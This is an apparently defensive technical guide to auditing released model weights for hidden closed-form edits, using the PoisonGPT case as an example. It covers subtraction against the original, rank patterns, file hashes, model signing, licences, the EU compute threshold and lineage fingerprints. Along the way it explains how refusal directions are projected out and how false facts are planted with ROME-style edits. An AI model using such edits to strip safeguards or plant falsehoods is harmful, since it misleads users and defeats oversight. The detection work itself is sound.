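# Detecting undisclosed closed-form edits to released model weights

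## What closed-form edits change, and what an auditor can see

A closed-form edit uses a formula to compute a change to a trained model's weights, with little or no further training. The weights are the numbers learned in training, billions of them in a large language model, and they determine how the model responds to any input. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, mostly through Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. Anyone can then alter a model and upload the result, either as a new model or as a supposed copy of the original.

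Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, write a closed-form edit as θ′ = θ + Δ, where θ is all the model's weights and Δ comes from a calculation rather than from gradient descent. Gradient descent, the ordinary way to train a model, runs examples through it, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, many thousands of times. Computing Δ can take seconds or minutes. The sum θ + Δ has exactly as many numbers as θ, in the same arrangement, so the edited checkpoint (a saved set of weights) can keep the original's file names, file sizes and tensor shapes (a tensor is an array of numbers). The edited model also runs at the same speed, so the things a user normally looks at after a download don't reveal the edit.

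In *PoisonGPT*, a demonstration for the company Mithril Security, Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon and to answer other questions as before. They uploaded the result to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", without the "h". The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1%. Mithril had a product to promote, a tool it was building for proving where models come from, and a toxicity benchmark was unlikely to detect a false claim about the moon. Still, the case makes it hard to treat a good general score as evidence that nobody has altered a model.

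An auditor has the checkpoint under examination (the candidate) and sometimes the original checkpoint to compare it with (the reference). What the auditor can hope to find depends on which weights an edit changes.

### Weights, the residual stream and rank

A language model handles text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector and leave what was already there in place. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step at layer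 l as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the output of attention and m(l) the output of the MLP. The running vector h is the residual stream. Since every layer only adds to it, the final vector equals the token's starting vector plus the sum of all the attention and MLP outputs along the way.

Most of the computation in each block is multiplication by weight matrices. A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another by multiplication. For example, if the matrix W has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the input (1, 1) produces (3·1 + 0·1, 4·1 + 5·1) = (3, 9). Real weight matrices work the same way but have thousands of rows and columns. The last matrix in each block matters most here because its output is added directly to the residual stream. These last matrices are called residual writers. Each layer has two of them, the attention output matrix and the MLP down-projection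 matrix, so a model with 32 layers has 64.

Two further ideas from linear algebra come up in almost every test. Any matrix takes a certain set of perpendicular input directions to a set of perpendicular output directions and stretches each by some factor. The stretching factors are its singular values. For the small matrix W they are about 6.7 and 2.2. The rank of a matrix is the number of singular values that are not zero. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, use the equivalent form

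M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which each term is a singular value σ times an output direction u times an input direction v. (The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row.) A matrix with a single such term has rank one. All its columns are multiples of one column, so although it may fill a very large grid, very few numbers describe it. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, an MLP down-projection matrix has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, or about 58.7 million entries. A rank-one change can alter all of them, yet 18,432 numbers are enough to write it down.

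### The projection edit

A projection edit weakens or removes whatever a residual writer puts out along one chosen direction. The formula is

W′ = W − α r(rᵀW)

where W is the original matrix, W′ the edited one, and r a unit vector, meaning a vector of length 1, that marks the direction in the residual stream. The row rᵀW gives, for each input to the matrix, how far that input pushes the output along r. Multiplying this row by r rebuilds the part of W that is responsible for the push, and the edit subtracts a share α of it. That share is the edit strength.

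For the matrix above, with r = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 1, the row rᵀW is (0.6·3 + 0.8·4, 0.6·0 + 0.8·5) = (5, 4). Multiplying r by this row gives a matrix with rows (3, 2.4) and (4, 3.2). Subtracting that matrix from W gives W′, with rows (0, −2.4) and (0, 1.8). Before the edit, the input (1, 1) produced (3, 9), whose component along r is 9. It now produces (−2.4, 1.8), whose component along r is 0.6·(−2.4) + 0.8·1.8 = 0. The component perpendicular to r is unchanged.

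All four entries of W have changed, but the weight difference ΔW = W′ − W has rank one, and both its columns are multiples of r. The edit also reduced the rank of the matrix from two to one, leaving singular values of 3 and 0. A weaker edit leaves less evidence, because rᵀW′ = (1 − α) rᵀW and the output along r reaches zero only at full strength. At α = 0.5, the edited rows are (1.5, −1.2) and (2, 3.4), and rᵀW′ is (2.5, 2), half its original value. An auditor also has to know how the file stores its matrices, because some libraries store them transposed, which puts r on the other side of W.

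People usually estimate r from differences in activations, the vectors a model computes while it runs, between two contrasting groups of texts. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) compared requests that a model refuses with requests it answers. This gives a refusal direction, whose removal worries auditors most. The same arithmetic can serve other purposes. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) use it to make models less toxic. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, they found that the two strongest directions separating toxic from non-toxic text corresponded to swear words, while the next two corresponded to ordinary topics such as politics. Their method, ProFS, projects a few toxic directions out of MLP matrices at full strength, and they describe the result as a drop-in replacement with the same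 architecture. If k directions are removed, the weight difference in each edited matrix has rank at most k.

Uppaal and colleagues edit only MLP matrices, and only from a certain layer upward. To remove a direction r from the whole residual stream, an editor must also edit the other matrices that write to it, because any of them can put r back. The same r then recurs across the edited matrices. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce this pattern, so it is one of the more useful things an auditor can look for.

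### Edits that change a fact

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin used a different kind of edit, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues introduced in their work on factual associations. ROME adds a rank-one matrix to one MLP down-projection matrix so that the model gives a new answer about one subject.

The method depends on a finding about where models recall facts. Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual statements, scrambled the model's representation of the subject's name, and then restored internal states one at a time to see how much of the right answer's probability came back. At the last token of the name, restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers brought back up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that a middle MLP works rather like a lookup table, in which the down-projection matrix W maps a key vector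 k that encodes the subject to a value vector v = Wk that encodes something about the subject.

To change the entry, ROME computes

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- W is the original down-projection matrix and W′ the edited one.
- k\* is the key for the subject, averaged over several short contexts in which its name appears.
- v\* is the target value, an output vector that leads the model to give the new answer.
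- C is a matrix that records how strongly ordinary text uses each key direction; Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia. C⁻¹ is its inverse, which steers the change away from heavily used directions.
- Λ (capital lambda) is a column vector: the gap between the wanted output v\* and the present output Wk\*, divided by a number that makes the sum come out right.

Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The small matrix shows how the edit can leave other outputs unchanged. Suppose for simplicity that C is the identity matrix, which changes nothing it multiplies, and let k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (1, 6). The original output is Wk\* = (3, 4), so Λ = (−2, 2), and the edited matrix W′ has rows (1, 0) and (6, 5). The key (1, 0) now returns (1, 6), while the key (0, 1) still returns (0, 5). In a real model, the keys for different subjects overlap a little, so the edit may also change other answers.

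In ROME, only the weight update is closed-form. Gradient descent first finds v\* in at most 20 steps, without changing any weights. The complete edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on a single graphics card.

Two later methods extend ROME. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which spreads thousands of new facts over several MLP layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). In a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time. As in ROME, gradient descent finds the target vectors and a formula then gives the change to each matrix. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the update Δ to a weight matrix W by a projection matrix P, which confines the update to directions that keys for preserved knowledge do not use. For every such key k₀, (W + ΔP)k₀ = Wk₀, so the outputs stay the same, apart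 from a small approximation error because the unused directions are estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia facts.

The number of edited facts affects what an auditor can see in the weights. A single ROME edit produces a rank-one difference in one matrix. A MEMIT batch of u facts can produce a difference of rank up to u in each of several matrices, so "low rank" is no longer a useful description when there are thousands of facts. AlphaEdit makes behavioural tests harder instead, because its constraint is designed to keep the model's other answers unchanged.

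### Other changes to the weights

Most altered checkpoints on Hugging Face are ordinary adaptations, not undisclosed closed-form edits. Each kind of adaptation leaves its own pattern in ΔW.

| Change | What someone does | Typical weight difference from the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on chosen examples | Small changes in most or all matrices, usually of high rank |
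| Merged low-rank adapter (LoRA) | Trains a compact update and adds it to the weights | Low rank in each adapted matrix |
| Model merging | Averages or otherwise combines the weights of several models | A blend of the differences between the parents |
| Pruning | Sets small or unimportant weights to zero | Minus the old weight where one vanished, zero elsewhere |
| Quantisation | Rounds the weights to fewer bits to save memory | Small rounding errors in nearly every entry |
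| Projection edit | Subtracts the output along r | Rank one in each edited residual writer, with r recurring |
| Rank-one fact edit | Adds a new key and value | Rank one in a single MLP matrix |

On a literal reading, merging, pruning and quantisation are closed-form too, since nobody has to train anything to carry them out. What separates the edits in the last two rows is that they are targeted: the editor picks a direction or a fact and computes the change that affects it. The adapter row deserves particular attention. A merged LoRA also leaves a low-rank difference, and it may be entirely benign, so low rank on its own does not establish a closed-form edit. (It can equally be a trained adapter that somebody built to do harm, which is a different problem.)

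The same weights can also undergo more than one of these changes. Rounding the projected matrix from the earlier example to whole numbers gives rows (0, −2) and (0, 2), which changes its output along r from exactly zero to (0, 0.4). A user who downloads a quantised copy of an edited model gets this kind of inexact edit, even if nobody intended it.

Released models are routinely modified for harmless reasons. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which ones descend from which. One of their examples, IBM's language model granite-3.1, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, five were fine-tunes and 13 were quantisations. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM leaderboard, a public ranking hosted by Hugging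 Face, are merged models, and notes that merging can require little more than choosing a few mixing coefficients.

Many users never touch the original publisher's files. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied the complete download history of Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025 and found a growing layer of intermediaries who quantise, fine-tune and repackage other developers' models. Lmstudio-community, an account that distributes such converted copies, received 16.4% of all downloads of models created in the last year of that period, more than any other developer. Every one of these copies has a different hash (a short code computed from a file's contents) from the publisher's original, so a mismatch is very weak evidence of tampering unless the file is presented as the original.

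### Four audit situations

The tests open to an auditor depend mainly on what material is at hand.

**A trusted original is available.** The auditor is best placed when they have a reference whose origin is secure, for instance because the publisher signed it, and can subtract it, matrix by matrix, from the candidate. EleutherAI's own GPT-J-6B was available when the look-alike account was online. ROME changes one matrix, so subtraction would have identified that matrix and shown a difference of rank one, apart from rounding, without the auditor having to guess that the edit was about the moon landing.

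**The parent is uncertain.** The candidate's page names no parent, or names one that the auditor has reason to doubt. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) report in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face specify their parent, and that more than half have no model card, the page of documentation that normally accompanies a model. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67%. The two counts are hard to reconcile, though they come from different snapshots. A card is also the uploader's own account, and many are nearly empty. The auditor then has to identify the parent before subtracting anything, and subtracting a close relative instead can hide an edit. If the candidate descends from a chat model and the auditor compares it with the base model underneath, the difference contains all of the chat training, and a rank-one edit may be hard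 to detect in it. A merged candidate has several parents, so subtracting any one of them is not enough to isolate an edit.

**Only the candidate's weights are available.** The original may be private, withdrawn, or unidentified. In Youssef and colleagues' experiments on fact edits, the investigator has the edited matrix and the rest of the model, but not the original matrix or any hint of which fact changed. The auditor has to look for irregularities within the checkpoint, such as matrices that write to the residual stream but all have unusually little output along one shared direction, or a fact edit that stands out among a matrix's largest singular values. Without an unedited copy for comparison, it is hard to know what counts as unusual.

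**The model can only be queried.** It runs on someone else's server, so the auditor sees the text it returns and perhaps the token probabilities, but not the weights. A change to refusal tends to affect a whole class of requests, so a well-chosen set of prompts has a fair chance of revealing it. An edit to a single fact shows up only when a prompt involves that fact, and the auditor usually has no idea which fact to ask about.

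An auditor with more access can run more tests, including all those possible with less. An auditor who has a trusted original can compare its weights with the candidate's, examine the candidate's weights alone, and run prompts through the candidate. Agreement between different kinds of test is stronger evidence than any one result.

### Measuring how well a test works

Most of these tests give each candidate a score that is higher when an edit is more likely, and the auditor flags every candidate above some threshold. The detection rate is the share of edited models that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless models that it flags.

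Suppose a test gives four edited models the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless models the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the four edited models and one of the five harmless ones, for a detection rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive but lowers the detection rate to 50%. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

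AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen edited model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The example contains 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The edited models with scores 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all five harmless models, the one with 0.6 scores higher than four, and the one with 0.3 scores higher than three. That makes 17 of 20 pairs, or an AUROC of 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

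AUROC can overstate how well a test works at the strict threshold an auditor has to use. If a handful of harmless models score above every edited one, the AUROC may still be excellent, but any threshold high enough to avoid false alarms misses every edited model. A trial also needs many harmless models to measure a low false positive rate. With only five, the measured rate can only move in steps of 20 percentage points. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a test has to produce no false alarms on about 300 harmless models.

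A test's measured false positive rate also depends on which harmless models the researchers used. A test that separates edited checkpoints from untouched originals may have a much higher false positive rate on merged adapters, quantised copies and other everyday derivatives, which are most of the files an auditor will examine.

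## Checking the declaration, the file hash and the signature

An audit usually begins with what the distributor wrote about the model, because reading it takes little effort and gives the later tests a definite claim to check. The auditor notes which model and version the candidate is said to derive from, and what changes the distributor reports making. If the distributor describes the candidate as an untouched copy, its weight files should match the publisher's bit for bit. If it is described as a quantised copy, its weights should differ from the original's only by rounding errors.

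### Model cards and licence notices

On Hugging Face, the uploader makes these claims in the model card and its tags. Some uploaders declare closed-form edits openly. For example, Uppaal's *gpt-j-ProFS-toxicity* is a copy of GPT-J edited with ProFS, the projection method for reducing toxicity, and its tags include "model-editing" and "activation-editing". Hugging Face sorts declared derivatives into fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantisations, none of which fits a closed-form edit well, so even an honest uploader may list one as a fine-tune. Most uploaders name no parent model, so omitting this information from the card is normal and hardly counts against a model.

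A licence can oblige the distributor to disclose more. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004) requires anyone who passes on modified files to mark them with "prominent notices stating that You changed the files". GPT-J carries this licence, and so does Google's latest open-weight family, according to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026). Older Gemma models remain under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (last modified April 2026), which impose almost the same duty. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) has no such clause.

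| Licence | Must a distributor mark changed files? | What else must go with a modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Yes | A copy of the licence and the existing copyright and attribution notices |
| Gemma Terms of Use | Yes | A copy of the terms, a notice file and Google's restrictions on use |
| Llama 4 Community License | No | A copy of the agreement, a notice file and the words "Built with Llama" |

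Even where the duty exists, a distributor only has to state that the files changed, not how, so "modified from Gemma 4" would be enough for both a refusal edit and a harmless format conversion. The Apache licence also dates from a time when a modified file was usually source code that people would open and read. Hardly anyone reads a weight file, so in practice the notice has to go in the model card for people to see it.

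License requirements to declare changes also do little for users of hosted models. The Apache conditions apply to people who distribute copies, and a company that edits a model and runs it on its own servers distributes none. Google's older terms count hosted access as distribution, but they require the change notices to be on files, which users of a hosted service never receive.

Meta's agreement requires anyone who uses Llama to create or improve a model, and then distributes that model, to put "Llama" at the beginning of its name. Meta has the same rule for Llama 3.2. The rule helps an auditor identify the parent model, but it also makes the name of an edited Llama that follows it closer to the original's than it would otherwise be. A separate clause restricts the use of Meta's names and marks. It may cover someone who passes off an edited model as Meta's own release, but it does not require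 someone who openly edits a model to describe the edit.

A modification notice helps detection by narrowing down what the auditor has to explain. A missing notice breaches the licence only if somebody changed the files, which is what the auditor is trying to find out.

### The European Union's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act places documentation duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the person or organisation that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another developer's model also becomes a provider. The European Commission (2025) says in its guidelines that this happens only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm that the Act associates with the most capable models). Its indicative criterion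 is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

A closed-form edit comes nowhere near this. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Llama 3 8B has about 8 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations

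A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Now suppose someone makes a projection edit and estimates the direction r from 200 short prompts of 50 tokens each, or 10,000 tokens. Running a model without training it costs about 2 × N operations per token:

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁴ = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations

Changing the weights adds very little computation. The 64 residual writers contain about 2.4 billion entries, so a few operations on each total about 10¹⁰. Even if all of this counted as training, the edit would use about 1.5 billion times less computation than the threshold.

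A smaller model wouldn't bring the edit any closer to the threshold. The threshold is a third of 6ND, or 2ND, and estimating the direction from t tokens takes 2Nt operations. N cancels, so the ratio of the threshold to the edit's compute is D/t, the number of training tokens divided by the number of tokens the editor ran. For modifiers who cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, the Commission gives fallback thresholds of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The lower threshold is still about 200 million times the compute used for the edit in this example.

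The gap exists because the Commission expects a modification to involve training on additional data, so that the compute used roughly tracks how much the model changed. That is sensible for fine-tuning, but a projection edit needs no training and can still change how a model responds to a whole class of dangerous requests.

One could therefore argue that removing refusal from a model with systemic risk changes that risk significantly, and so makes the editor a provider however little compute the edit used. The one-third compute criterion is only indicative, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines says that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that each case needs its own assessment. But the same FAQ says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and gives the one-third figure as the test, so an auditor shouldn't expect an edited model to come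 with EU paperwork.

The paperwork might not reach the auditor either. A modifier who does become a provider has to document only the modification, and must share that documentation with companies that build the model into their products and, on request, with the authorities. Open-source releases without systemic risk can be exempt even from this. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, which may make large companies more careful about their documentation but will probably have less effect on an anonymous uploader.

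### Hashes and pinned revisions

The file check works even if the distributor is dishonest. The auditor computes the weight file's hash, usually with SHA-256, which produces 256 bits, written as 64 characters. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given one. If the file's SHA-256 hash matches that of the publisher's file, the auditor can therefore rule out any edit since publication.

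Large models come in several weight files, and the auditor has to hash all of them. A single ROME edit changes one matrix, which is normally stored in one file, so every other file would still match. Some repositories also hold the same weights in two formats, and a user who checks one format may run the other.

The auditor needs a comparison hash from the original publisher's repository or, better, from a signed list. Hugging Face shows a SHA-256 hash for each large file, but the hash on the candidate's own page is computed from the candidate file, edited or not, so a match shows only that the download arrived intact.

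The auditor should also record the revision. Hugging Face repositories use Git, a version-control system that gives every saved state, or revision, an identifier. The default label, "main", points to the latest revision. If an auditor approves "main" on Monday and a colleague downloads it on Friday, the colleague may get different weights if the owner has uploaded new ones in between. Pinning the revision, which means requesting the model by that revision's identifier, prevents this.

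A new revision may leave the weights unchanged. The eighth commit (saved change) in Uppaal's repository, whose identifier begins with 6f02751, only updated the documentation. Pinning also identifies which of several official versions the auditor is using. EleutherAI released GPT-J with 32 bits per weight and, on a separate branch of the same repository, with 16. Uppaal's edited copy takes up 12.1 GB for about six billion weights, or 16 bits each, so its files wouldn't match EleutherAI's 32-bit files even if Uppaal had edited nothing.

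### What a signature binds together

A list of hashes is only as reliable as its source, and a digital signature lets a user check the source. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, which anyone can check with the public key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has adapted this to models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature file that travels beside the model. It contains a manifest, which lists every file in the package with its hash, and a single signature over the whole manifest. The package can include configuration files and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) as well as the weights. Verification involves three comparisons:

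1. The verifier recomputes the hash of each file and compares it with the manifest.
2. The verifier checks the signature on the manifest with the public key.
3. The verifier checks that this key belongs to the publisher they expected.

Suppose somebody edits one matrix in a signed model. The file's hash will no longer match the one in the manifest. If the editor also updates the hash in the manifest, the original signature will no longer match the manifest. If the editor then signs the new manifest with their own key, both of these checks will pass, and only comparing the signing key with the publisher's can expose the change. People are most likely to get this last check wrong, because a report of a valid signature looks reassuring no matter who signed.

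With Sigstore, an open-source signing system that OMS supports, the signer logs in to an identity provider, such as a company's login service. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that a certificate authority named Fulcio then certifies that the public key belongs to that identity, and a public log named Rekor records the signature. A publisher can watch the log for signatures it did not make. Publishers can instead sign OMS manifests with bare keys or ordinary certificates, including certificates they issue to themselves. A self-issued certificate can contain any name, so the verifier needs another way to confirm whose it is.

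The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the user to supply the expected identity and the identity provider. These details have to come from the publisher's official documentation. If a user copies them from the page of a suspect model, the check only shows whether the uploader signed the upload.

IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to check that they have downloaded the full weight files, that nobody has added, removed or modified any file in the folder, and that the signature belongs to a particular IBM address, Granite.Preview. For a set of Granite 4.1 adapters, IBM's *granitelib core r1.0* specifies a different address, Granite-sign. Checking those adapters against Granite.Preview would fail even if the files were intact.

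### Who signs models in 2026

IBM has gone further than most developers in signing its models. When it announced Granite 4.0, IBM described signing every checkpoint in that family on Hugging Face as a new practice, and it later signed the Granite 4.1 adapters. Red Hat, which IBM owns, distributes a Granite 3.1 model as a signed software image and explains how to verify it with Red Hat's own key. That signature authenticates Red Hat's package, and the user relies on Red Hat to have put the right IBM weights inside.

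NVIDIA's NGC catalogue is adopting the OMS standard, according to HiddenLayer, a security company that helped to write it. When the signing software reached version 1.0, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that Kaggle and Hugging Face gave no indication that an uploaded model matched what its developers had trained. They recommended verifying a model at upload, before deployment, and whenever someone builds a new model from it.

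Even a well-known model may not be signed, so an auditor has to check the publisher's documentation for a signature. If there isn't one, the best substitute is the set of hashes in the publisher's own repository at a pinned revision, though the auditor still has to trust the hub and the security of the publisher's account. A missing signature is not evidence of an edit if the publisher never signed the model. It is more suspicious when the publisher signs its whole family of models and the candidate, presented as one of them, lacks a signature file.

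### PoisonGPT as a test case

The 2023 PoisonGPT demonstration, in which a model gives a false answer about the moon landing, is a convenient case for trying these checks. Huynh and Hardouin imagined a school that downloads the model for a history chatbot and passes the false answer on to its students. They uploaded one copy under the misspelt organisation name "EleuterAI" and another under the name of their own company, Mithril Security. After they said publicly that the model was malicious, Hugging Face disabled the look-alike repository, *gpt-j-6B*, whose page later showed only a notice that it had broken the site's terms. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures and misuse, also describes the case.

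Reading the account name letter by letter would have exposed the first copy. Huynh and Hardouin thought this impersonation easy to defend against, because only EleutherAI's administrators can upload under the real name, so it relies on users mistyping or misreading the name. The same check would not have exposed the second copy, whose owner used its own real name.

Comparing hashes would have shown a mismatch if the user had taken the reference hash from the real EleutherAI page. A user who was already on the look-alike page might well have taken the reference hash from there too, and the two hashes would have matched.

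Even a proper hash mismatch would have been ambiguous, because saving a model again with Hugging Face's software can change the layout and precision of its files. An honest re-upload could therefore have failed the same check. Mithril Security's *gpt-j-6B* (2023) has two commits, both from 2 July 2023, and neither message mentions an edit. The second message is "Upload GPTJForCausalLM", the default that Hugging Face's software supplies when someone uploads a model of this type.

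A signature would have helped most, but the OpenSSF software would not be released for almost two years. If EleutherAI had signed GPT-J and the user had required EleutherAI's signature, the look-alike would have failed the check. A user who accepted any valid signature could have accepted one made by the impersonator.

The remaining checks would have achieved little. Pinning the revision would have kept users on the edited weights. The Apache licence required a notice of the change, but someone impersonating EleutherAI would have no reason to provide one.

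### What a mismatch or a valid signature leaves open

Every quantised or converted copy fails a comparison with the original's hashes, even if nobody has edited it. One way to distinguish these copies from edited ones is to repeat the conversion. If the uploader names the tool, its version and its settings, and the tool gives the same output every time, the auditor can convert the trusted original and compare the result with the candidate. A match rules out any edit, but a mismatch may only mean that the uploader left out a setting.

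The auditor can also hash each matrix separately. This avoids mismatches caused by differences in how the software arranged the matrices into files, but it works only if both copies store their numbers at the same precision. The pattern of mismatches can then help identify the kind of edit. A single ROME edit changes only one matrix. A projection edit applied to every residual writer in a 32-layer model changes 64 matrices, and perhaps also the token embedding table, while ordinary fine-tuning often changes nearly every matrix. Hashes don't show the size or shape of a change, so the auditor has to subtract one copy of the matrix from the other to see them.

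A valid signature shows only that a model has not changed since it was signed, so the confidence Maruseac and Wickens promise users in their introduction to OMS, that their models are "legitimate and unmodified", is justified only from that point. Someone with access to the weights could edit them after training but before signing, and the signature would then protect the edited version. A publisher can also edit its own model, for instance to make it less toxic, and properly sign the result. A comparison against the signed original will miss any edit that the original already contains.

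To close this gap, a publisher would have to bind the weights to a record of how it made them. Huynh and Hardouin argued for this in 2023 and pointed out that outsiders can't check by repeating the training, because randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to arrive at the same weights and the cost is often prohibitive. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) proposes tamper-proof records of a model's metadata, and the OpenSSF group plans to work with the coalition to add details such as training data sources and hardware to its own format. A signature on such a record would prevent anybody else from rewriting it later, but the publisher's statements could still be false.

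### Adapters and runtime code

The checks so far cover the base weight files, but someone can get the effect of an edit without changing those files. An unmerged LoRA adapter stays in a separate file, and the software adds it to the base weights when it loads the model or applies it alongside them. Since a projection edit is also low-rank, an adapter can hold exactly the same change. The base file would then have the publisher's hash and a valid signature, even though the running model has been edited. IBM signs each of its Granite 4.1 adapters separately. Each signature covers all the files in that adapter's folder, and users have to verify it in addition to the base model's signature.

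The change can also be in the program that runs the model. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a refusal direction this way, using code that projected it out of the residual stream during generation. The files on disk were unchanged, so a hash check on the weights and every weight comparison would pass, even though harmful compliance rose in all four models they tested.

The auditor therefore has to check everything that affects the running model. This includes the repository's weights, adapters, configuration, tokenizer, chat template (which formats a conversation before the model reads it) and any custom code that the loading software executes. An OMS manifest can cover all of these, but some verification tools, such as IBM's command, let the user name paths to ignore, and a careless entry could exclude a file that matters. The serving software usually comes from somewhere else and needs its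 own check. Users who run the model on their own machine can inspect that software. Users who rely on someone else to run the model need attestation of the running service, because a signature on the published files does not show which files the server loaded.

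## Identifying the model a checkpoint came from

When a candidate's files match no signed original, the auditor can still subtract the parent model's weights from the candidate's. The subtraction works entry by entry, so it needs the exact release that was edited. Weights from separate training runs don't resemble each other entry by entry, even if the models share an architecture, and subtracting one set from the other usually gives a difference larger than either set.

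If the model card names a parent, the auditor should treat the name as a hypothesis and test it. If it names none, the auditor can start with the configuration. Comparing the number of layers, the matrix shapes and the tokenizer rules out most other models within minutes, but it can't confirm a parent. OpenLLaMA and Amber, for example, have the same architecture as Meta's Llama, but their developers trained them from scratch. To identify the parent, the auditor needs a lineage fingerprint, which is a measurement of weights or behaviour that shows which model another descends from.

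### Comparing weights and activations

An early fingerprint treats all of a model's weights as one long vector. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) observed in *HuRef* that later training hardly changes this vector's direction once pretraining has converged. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For independently trained models, it is close to 0.

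Someone can defeat this comparison by reordering the dimensions of the residual stream throughout the model, which changes the matrices but not the output. Zeng and colleagues therefore also compare products of matrices in which the reordering cancels. If P is the reordering, the embedding table X becomes XP and the attention query matrix W becomes PᵀW. Since PPᵀ is the identity matrix, the product XPPᵀW is still XW.

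Heavy further training weakens both measures. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 7B with its descendants while testing its own method. Vicuna, a chat model trained on 370 million further tokens, had a plain cosine of 0.9985 with its parent. Code Llama, trained on 500 billion further tokens, had a plain cosine of 0.0105 and a matrix-product score of 0.2550.

Their own method, REEF, compares activations. Both models read the same 200 or so texts, and for each model the auditor fills in a table K that records how similar the model's internal vectors are for every pair of texts. After centring the tables (subtracting row and column averages), REEF computes

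CKA = ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖)

which is the cosine similarity between the two tables. CKA stands for centred kernel alignment. The tables relate texts to texts, so the models can have different widths, and reordering the dimensions has no effect. Descendants of Llama 2 7B averaged 0.96 and unrelated models 0.24. Code Llama scored 0.99. The choice of texts matters, though: the gap between related and unrelated models was about 0.8 with questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, but only about 0.5 with ToxiGen. Most of these comparisons also involve a single parent, so they say little about how often a fixed threshold would give a wrong answer.

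### Testing for independence

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that comes closer to having a known error rate. It checks whether two models started from separate random weights, using the fact that the hidden units inside an MLP come in an arbitrary order. If two models were trained independently, unit 7 of one is no more likely to resemble unit 7 of the other than unit 5,000. A fine-tuned model, however, inherits its parent's order.

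For each layer, the test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and measures how closely the pairing follows the original order. It then computes a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this close if the models were independent, and combines the p-values from all layers. An auditor who calls two models related whenever the combined p-value is below 0.01 will wrongly flag about 1% of independent pairs. This error rate holds whatever data the developers used, provided that at least one of the models had ordinary training that treats all hidden units alike.

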